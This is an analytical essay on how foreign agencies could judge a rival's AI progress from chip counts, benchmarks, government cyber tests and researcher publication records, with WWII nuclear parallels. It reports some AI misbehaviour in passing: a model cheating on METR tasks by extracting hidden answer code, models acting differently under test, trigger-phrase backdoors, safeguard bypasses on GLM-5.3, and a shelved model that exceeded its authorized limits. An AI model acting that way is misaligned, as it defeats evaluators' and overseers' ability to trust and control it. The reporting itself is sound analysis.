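The estimates are also less certain than they look. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't test improvements in training data, which may matter more than model design. In a small experiment, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared model designs and training data from 2019 with later ones. On what the post calls a naive reading, better data explains most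 of the progress up to 2024. A program that filters web pages is as hard for outsiders to see as a new model design. Purchased data can leave a commercial trail, since at least one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

Scale dependence is most reassuring about a small secret laboratory, which might invent a method on one server but would need a large cluster to get much out of it. Scher expects violators to want to use big monitored clusters for this reason, and he proposes that inspectors review the training code there for novel methods. The review would require the owner's cooperation and could not cover a large cluster that inspectors don't know about.

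We can be much less confident that outsiders would notice an algorithmic advance in a state with a big AI industry, because that state can test a method inside a data center everyone already knows about. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws would take about seven hours on 10,000 H100s, and from outside they would look like normal use of the data center.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, chip counts are more useful than Barnett's results suggest. Much of the apparent progress in methods would come from running a few well-known methods with more compute. An analyst who knew how a rival's compute was growing could predict much of that progress, but would still miss a new method as important as the transformer.

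### How wrong could a correct chip count be?

Suppose an analyst correctly reports that a rival has 100,000 H100s and will still have 100,000 in two years. The analyst assumes that methods improve threefold a year, but the true rate is sixfold.

- Assumed: 100,000 × 3 × 3 = 900,000 H100s running today's methods.
- True: 100,000 × 6 × 6 = 3.6 million H100s running today's methods.

The estimate is too low by a factor of four. The error doubles every year, so after three years it would be a factor of eight. If the analyst instead assumes sixfold progress and the true rate is threefold, after two years the rival looks four times as strong as it is. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fourfold error equals about ten months of that growth.

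Both rates in the example are realistic. The same report cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated the rate from the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale and compared the results with training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

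| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Not given as a yearly range | Selected methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Not given | Cost of running open models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | Training compute at the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80 percent interval) | The author's guess for all stages of training |
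| MIRI | 60× | Depends on how the trends are combined | Training compute needed to catch up |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. His figure is only a rough guess, even though his company can see its own unpublished methods.

The estimates differ partly because researchers rarely know how much compute went into a model. They also depend on which models researchers compare. Ho and colleagues had to work out how much extra compute alone improves a model, but they had enough data for only three families of Meta's models. Results from two of the families implied that methods improved four- or fivefold a year, while results from the third implied twentyfold. Ho and colleagues had no good explanation for the difference.

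Unlike most of the others, MIRI's high figure is for a developer that is catching up. Such a developer knows its goal is achievable and can learn from published work or from a leader's model, so it should progress faster than the leader did. An analyst who used a single rate for both would therefore underestimate the follower.

Past rates may also be a poor guide if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It did in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate at which methods become more efficient, and knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens. Such an acceleration would be especially hard to detect by counting chips, since the count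 would not change.

Outsiders might instead notice an acceleration in test scores. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method raised an alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. When they applied it to real scores, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just below the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. Outsiders also can't learn anything from test scores about a model that nobody outside the company can test.

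### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3, which had come out a few weeks earlier. R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several tests, by DeepSeek's account. President Trump called R1's release a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the US intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American AI developers, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

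DeepSeek had not hidden its main methods. Barnett's catalog includes five innovations of its own, and DeepSeek had published four of them by the end of August 2024:

- January 2024: DeepSeekMoE.
- May 2024: multi-head latent attention.
- June 2024: a test confirming the value of an existing technique, in which a model learns to fill in missing text.
- August 2024: a better way to spread work among the parts of a model.
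- December 2024: its own version of multi-token prediction, in the technical report on V3.

There were other public clues. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media had been running glowing profiles of the company since 2023, describing its large new office and its goal of human-level AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024.

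DeepSeek's cost figure added to the shock. The V3 report gave the training cost as about $5.6 million, which was the price of renting the chips for V3's official training. The report said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the further training that produced R1. Among the excluded work, the published experiments behind the five innovations took 5.4 × 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimates. That would have taken eight H100s more than five years, or a thousand H100s about 16 days. DeepSeek's success was therefore poor evidence that a tiny secret laboratory could do the same, but it showed how far a company could get with much less hardware than observers expected.

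Warner blamed poor collection, saying that US agencies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low". The Cipher Brief emphasizes inattention more, arguing that the signs were visible to anyone who knew where to look and that the agencies still devoted most of their resources to traditional threats. It adds that US intelligence analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American technology companies, whose engineers could have helped them interpret DeepSeek's papers.

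For the methods, inattention is the better explanation, because agencies could read about them without a spy. A source inside DeepSeek could have added how many chips the company had and how well R1 was performing before its release. But neither explanation fully explains why American AI developers were surprised, since they had strong reasons to follow such papers. Readers can't tell from a paper on a more efficient method how good the next model will be, and the clues are easier to pick out in hindsight. It is also unclear how surprised the agencies were, since most of what they knew is classified. US agencies made a similar mistake about the first Soviet bomb, when they knew of the program but misjudged how soon it would succeed.

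### A secret that lasted four months

OpenAI tried to keep its own advance secret. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But it did not publish the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

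Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper describing its training. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. Epoch AI finds the quick catch-up less mysterious if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used a lot of distillation. R1 shows that another company could get similar results without access to OpenAI's recipe, but it does not prove that DeepSeek had rediscovered that exact recipe.

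Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had in 2024 could have missed that entire gain. A forecast of overall progress would have been less affected. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in test scores from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

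Competitors learned from o1's release that the approach worked, much as physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. Competitors could then try to reproduce the approach. This suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a foreign intelligence agency could assume that any strong AI company will have something similar within months of a product demonstrating a new method. One case is weak evidence for the exact delay, and a company with fewer chips or less skilled staff might take longer.

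The rule gives only a minimum estimate of what a rival can do. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's advance because the company sold o1 as a product. If OpenAI had used o1 only for its own research, competitors would have had no product to study and might not have known there was anything to copy. A state that cared more about secrecy than sales could keep its next method internal, and outsiders could then learn about it only from the people who worked on it or from stolen files.

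## Can a model's capabilities be judged without testing it?

Foreign seismometers can detect a nuclear test and measure its power, but an AI developer tests a model on its own servers, where outsiders may not notice. A foreign agency that wants to know what a rival's model can do has to test the model itself or estimate its abilities from other evidence. Even testers with good access to a model can reach very different conclusions about what it can do.

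### Why one model can have several scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and its score depends on how far it gets. Other tests are more like a whole job. In The Last Ones, a model has to work through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Both tests appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government bodies that test AI models in the two countries.

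A language model only produces text. Another program, called a *harness*, has to give it the task, carry out its commands and return the results. The harness also determines how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input.

The software used to test a model can greatly change its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official testing software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI's staff ran the same weights but kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3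 percent, with a sixth as much output.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

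| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it did far better in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. The 99.9 percent result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

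ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. An intelligence agency should care more about results from the other harness, because a rival will run its model with the best tools it has, but the Standard harness is the right one for measuring progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the other harness with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, so the gain was eightfold rather than nearly thirteenfold.

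Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

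- As failures: 11.3 hours (95 percent interval: 5 to 40 hours).
- Left out of the data: 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- As successes: more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably.

A person working full time would need more than five years to work 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, even though OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw reasoning. It still concluded, from other scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

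### What a foreign agency can test

How well a foreign agency can test a model depends on what the developer releases. A developer that publishes the weights is like a state that gives its rivals a working nuclear bomb to take apart. The agency can run the model on its own computers, repeat a test as often as it can afford, try different harnesses and train the model further, all without the developer learning what it asked.

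Chinese companies do this regularly. Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on September 17, and the American company Anthropic published one on September 29. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on October 30, and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

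Testers who have a model's weights can also find out what it would do without its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers then altered the model itself so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks.

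Full access doesn't guarantee a correct result. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the institute's tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did no special elicitation for them. Memorization can make tests overestimate a model. When the security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, memorized code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may have recalled some of those flaws instead of discovering them.

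The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase could pass every test that leaves out the phrase.

If a company sells access but keeps the weights, an agency can only partly test the model. The model runs on the company's servers, where the company can see the questions, refuse some of them, limit their number or change the model. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI, which published their assessment on July 23, ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was more uncertain than those for the other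 models.

A Chinese agency that relied on a paid account to judge American models would similarly tend to underestimate what the US government can do with them. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions have safeguards, so a foreign customer would be refused the exploits that the two governments obtained.

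And if a company uses a model only in-house, a foreign agency has nothing to test at all.

### What the government tests found

UK AISI and CAISI describe a statistical method for combining results from many tests into one scale. The method accounts for how hard each task is, so it can compare models that did not all do the same tasks. On the cyber scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time.

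Testers often express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find an American model that did about as well as the Chinese one and count the time between their releases. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later and found the model similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

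The British institute's main hacking test has 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to problems for people with ten or more years of experience, and a model gets five attempts at each. The institute also runs each model through The Last Ones ten times, with a limit of 100 million *tokens* (short pieces of text) per run. The table compares these results with CAISI's and with DeepSeek's own estimate, taken from CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

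| Chinese model | Tester | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| | DeepSeek | Its own comparison | 3 to 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
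| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |

Estimates of the gap for DeepSeek V4 range from three to eight months. They don't all measure the same thing, since the British tests cover only hacking. CAISI also used two sets of problems that no developer could have seen in advance, including a software test that it built. A company can tune its model to well-known public benchmarks, so CAISI's larger gap is not surprising.

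The gap also seems to grow with the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks, though the institute considers the second figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. GLM-5.3 shows a similar pattern. On ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, as Kumari reports, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed 56. A difference that small could be chance, and an agency that had seen only this result would have concluded that China had caught up. But in Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different test, according to The Straits Times.

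A model's general ranking can be a poor guide to a particular skill, as Kimi K3's results show. In July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general intelligence, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). But it did much worse in government hacking tests that month. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models finished in six and seven.

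None of the main testers is neutral. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. When it published a test of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates," according to NIST, which houses CAISI. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and its warning about GLM-5.3 supports its policy of keeping its weights private. Their interests differ, since Lutnick wanted to show that China was behind and Anthropic wanted to show that a Chinese model was dangerous. Anyone with enough chips can also check these testers' results by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests. American and British testers both produced the four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

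Outsiders can therefore learn a great deal about published models within weeks. Nuclear analysts rarely had information this good. However, the table covers only models that their developers chose to release.

### The models that stay inside

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many came with proofs a computer could check, and that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. A foreign mathematician can read the manuscripts and judge how difficult the problems were. But the collection doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve, how much compute each solution took or what the model can do outside mathematics. If OpenAI had withheld the manuscripts as well as the model, outsiders would have had no evidence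 of these abilities.

Companies also withhold models because they consider them dangerous. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Outsiders at least knew that these models existed, because Anthropic had announced its model and the press had reported OpenAI's decision.

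A state could be much more secretive. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an article from July 2026, describes three ways Beijing might respond once a Chinese company had a model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview. The company might publish the weights as usual. It might give ministries and large companies access before everyone else. Or the government might keep the real model for itself and let the company release a weakened version. Three of the newsletter's writers gave this last outcome a 10 to 20 percent chance. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45 percent and thought it the most likely of the three.

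Zhang points to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons program. Zhang argues that a model is easier to hide than mines and factories because China's total compute is very uncertain and many companies are running their own AI systems. A colleague who thinks secrecy is less likely believes Xi Jinping has learned from an earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce AI breakthroughs by itself. The colleague also doubts that companies will keep publishing their best models, because they need the income and the security services have little interest in giving everyone the same hacking tools. Reuters reported on July 7 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

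Publishing weights also brings China influence. The House Homeland Security Committee calls it a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese AI, and says China has begun the phase of making money from it. The dispute is therefore over whether Beijing would value a head start in hacking more than customers and influence.

The best evidence so far on whether Beijing withholds highly capable models is GLM-5.3, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks for safety testing and then published them, which suggests that Beijing was not yet withholding models at that level in the summer of 2026. But the release doesn't show that Zhipu or the government had nothing better, because foreign testers would have downloaded the same GLM-5.3 and reported the same scores even if a stronger model existed in secret.

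### Do developers know what they have built?

Even a well-placed source inside the company might not close this gap, because the people who build a model often don't know what it can do. When OpenAI first saw Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, its staff were "puzzled," because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. A spy who copied those first results would have sent home an authentic internal figure that was far too low. OpenAI discovered the mistake only because someone there studied the harness.

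Test designers have been surprised too. ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep needing more moves than people, even in the games they solved. But with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96 percent of the levels.

Models also develop some skills that their developers did not specifically train, usually called "emergent" capabilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu highlighted GLM-5.3's emergent cyber capabilities. Nuclear engineers face much less uncertainty of this kind. South Africa apparently never tested its bombs, but it did not have to worry that they would have a second, unexpected use.

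An inside source can still establish a minimum for a model's capabilities with some confidence. If the source reports that the model completed a 20-hour attack without help, and the model did not cheat, then it can do it. A report that the model failed is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better harness or a little more training might change the result. Even a perfectly honest and well-informed source may therefore be unable to give a maximum.

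### Estimating from chips and public models

When an agency can't test a model, it can still judge its capabilities from the developer's compute and previous releases. Compute is most useful for predicting large new models. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts overseas data centers from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, had missed its expected November release and might slip into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

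The link makes sense, because pretraining a new flagship takes a lot of chips. But the reports of delays come from people who know the companies' plans. Someone who had only counted chips would have had to guess how much work the companies could move to chips from the Chinese firm Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at a competitive level.

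Compute is a poor guide to improvements after pretraining. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek. GLM-5.2 never fully hijacked a program on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but GLM-5.3, released two months later, did so in 4 percent of tasks. An analyst watching for a new large pretraining run would not have expected this change.

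Distillation further weakens the link between chips and capability, because it gives a company some of the benefit of a rival's compute. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Moonshot of using it. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's design. Either distillation or design changes would make the model better than a chip count suggests.

Public models give firmer evidence, since a developer's best hidden model is presumably at least as good as the best one it has released. The usual next step is to assume that the other side's hidden models are as far behind as its public ones. By late 2026, estimates of how far China's public models lagged behind US ones ranged from three to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the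 leading US model scored 65, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

The assumption fails if the two sides hold their models back for different lengths of time. Suppose the public gap is six months, American companies wait two months before releasing a model, and Chinese companies wait five:

real gap = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay = 6 + 2 − 5 = 3 months.

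If Chinese companies released their models without delay, the real gap would be eight months. Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 suggests that its normal delays are short, and a company that earns its money by selling its models has good reason to keep them short. Analysts can therefore trust this method somewhat for commercial developers.

Judging a model without testing it works much less well when the model is built for a government, which doesn't need to publish results to attract customers. A state could take the published weights of GLM-5.3 and train them further on hacking in a known data center. Foreign analysts would know the starting point from the public model, but they couldn't tell from its scores or a count of the chips how much better the secret version had become at hacking.

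## What can be learned from where AI researchers go and what they stop publishing?

A secret model has no public test scores, but people still have to build it. Most people with the necessary skills have already published papers, spoken at conferences or publicly changed jobs. If they stop publishing or appearing in public, a rival may be able to guess why. During the Second World War, physicists and intelligence officers tried to judge foreign bomb projects this way, with mixed results.

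### The missing fission papers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own program. Flerov had helped discover a new kind of fission in 1940, and the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to that paper mattered too.

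Flerov was right about the United States, but the silence had begun before the American bomb program. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* shows that physicists imposed it on themselves. In the spring of 1939, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard tried to persuade American, British and French laboratories to hold back their results. The French team refused, partly because it doubted everyone would comply and feared competitors would publish first. By June 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and the American physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part, and President Roosevelt approved the atomic program only in October 1941, according to the essay *Are you really in a race?*.

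Someone who drew Flerov's conclusion in early 1941 would therefore have been wrong, or at least premature. American physicists were silent because they thought a bomb might be possible, but their government had not yet decided to build one. German scientists had also stopped publishing on fission and other military subjects when the war began, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb program. In 1945 Flerov joined a Soviet mission to Germany, which found that the German project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. He had drawn a correct conclusion about the United States and a mostly wrong one about Germany from the same kind of evidence.

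The silence was also less specific to fission than it seems in hindsight. TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Flerov also could not tell what the missing papers would have reported. In 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and they kept the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war.

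It is also unclear how much Flerov's letter influenced the Soviet government. Linda Hall Library says that Stalin promptly set up a program, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he may never have seen the letter. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. Readly's *The soviet union had invented the atomic bomb first?* (2024) reports that a spy had sent Moscow a secret British study of a uranium bomb in October 1941. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such reports were a ploy to make the Soviet Union waste money. An archive's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, says that both scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943.

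### The German physicists who stayed at their posts

The Allies knew which German physicists could work on a bomb, and tried to find out what they were doing. In Britain, the German-born physicist Rudolf Peierls checked the lecture lists of German universities. He found that most physicists were still teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which suggested that Germany had no crash program. Later, an American mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies into Europe to find the scientists and their papers. By late 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, seemed convinced that Germany had no nuclear weapons program.

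Others were not convinced. In mid-March 1945, the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, a member of Alsos, wrote that the Allies could still lose "if certain high explosives are developed in time." Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a self-published collection of documents, interprets this as fear of a German atomic bomb, although the quoted passage doesn't name one. The whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg, quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, says that this fear drove the American project's scientists until Germany surrendered.

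Lecture lists were good evidence against a German program as large as the American one, which took physicists away from universities all over the country. They couldn't rule out a smaller effort by people who still gave their lectures. German scientists had discovered fission, and the Allies could have lost the war if they wrongly concluded that Germany had no program. Evidence that most of the experts were leading ordinary lives was not enough to overcome the Allies' fears.

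### What AI researchers reveal about themselves

AI researchers leave a much fuller public record than wartime physicists did. They post papers online before journals review them, list their employers on professional networking sites and speak at conferences that publish their programs. Companies' job advertisements are also public. If a company that has never trained a large model advertises for engineers who can keep 10,000 chips working together, an analyst can guess that it plans to train one.

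Even companies that keep their methods secret often name their staff. The Economist analyzed 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China.

The most famous researchers would be especially hard to hide. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026), which appears to be an automated compilation of press reports, lists 14 moves between leading AI companies from January 2025 to late August 2026. In one, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. If he had vanished instead, reporters would have asked where he was. But 14 moves in 20 months must be a small fraction of all moves between these companies, and the press pays little attention to the engineers who do most of the work.

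### DeepSeek's author lists

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) show how much outsiders can learn from publication records. They collected the names of all 223 people credited on the Chinese company DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to early 2025. They found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research papers, and traced the careers of the 201 whose employers or universities it recorded. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

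| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| At US institutions for five years or more | 9 | 13 |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

Most of the researchers who had worked or studied in the United States returned to China. In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 had spent only one year in the United States. In the update, 70 percent of researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return.

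Zegart and Johnston wanted to inform American talent policy, but their data would also interest an intelligence agency. DeepSeek's papers listed contributors by role, providing a rough staff chart. The paper on its V2 model, from May 2024, lists 107 people under research and engineering, and the V3 paper, from December, lists 150. Anyone who read both could have seen that the technical team had grown by 40 percent before R1 surprised Washington the following month. The R1 paper also identifies 18 people as core contributors.

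Such counts can mislead, though, because papers differ in whom they count as authors. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and separately listed 53 other people, such as data annotators and designers. Later papers counted such staff as authors. Including them in the first count, the total rose from 139 to 197 during 2024. Leaving them out makes it look as if the total more than doubled.

American agencies have visa records for the researchers who came to the United States, and American professors remember them. To track the 145 who have apparently never left Chinese institutions, foreign agencies have to rely on Chinese records or sources inside China.

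Another 85 of the 356 people in the update (24 percent) have no known affiliation, up from 10 percent of those credited in the original study. In the original study, some of these people had no OpenAlex profile. Another 10 had a profile that listed no institution, and Zegart and Johnston thought they were probably junior researchers because they had published so little. A secret project could recruit people like them before they had published enough for anyone to notice them stop.

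### Two researchers with one name

The career data are less precise than the table suggests. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. Among the Chinese scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. Among the American scholars, 108 had none. OpenAlex also merged different people with the same name. One profile, for "zhang, zhiguo," listed three unrelated sets of institutions and probably combined three people.

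Some results in the DeepSeek study look like the product of merging different people's profiles. Its list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer center and a nonprofit for infants and toddlers. It also reports that Wenfeng Liang moved back and forth between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has that name, but published profiles describe his education and career as entirely Chinese.

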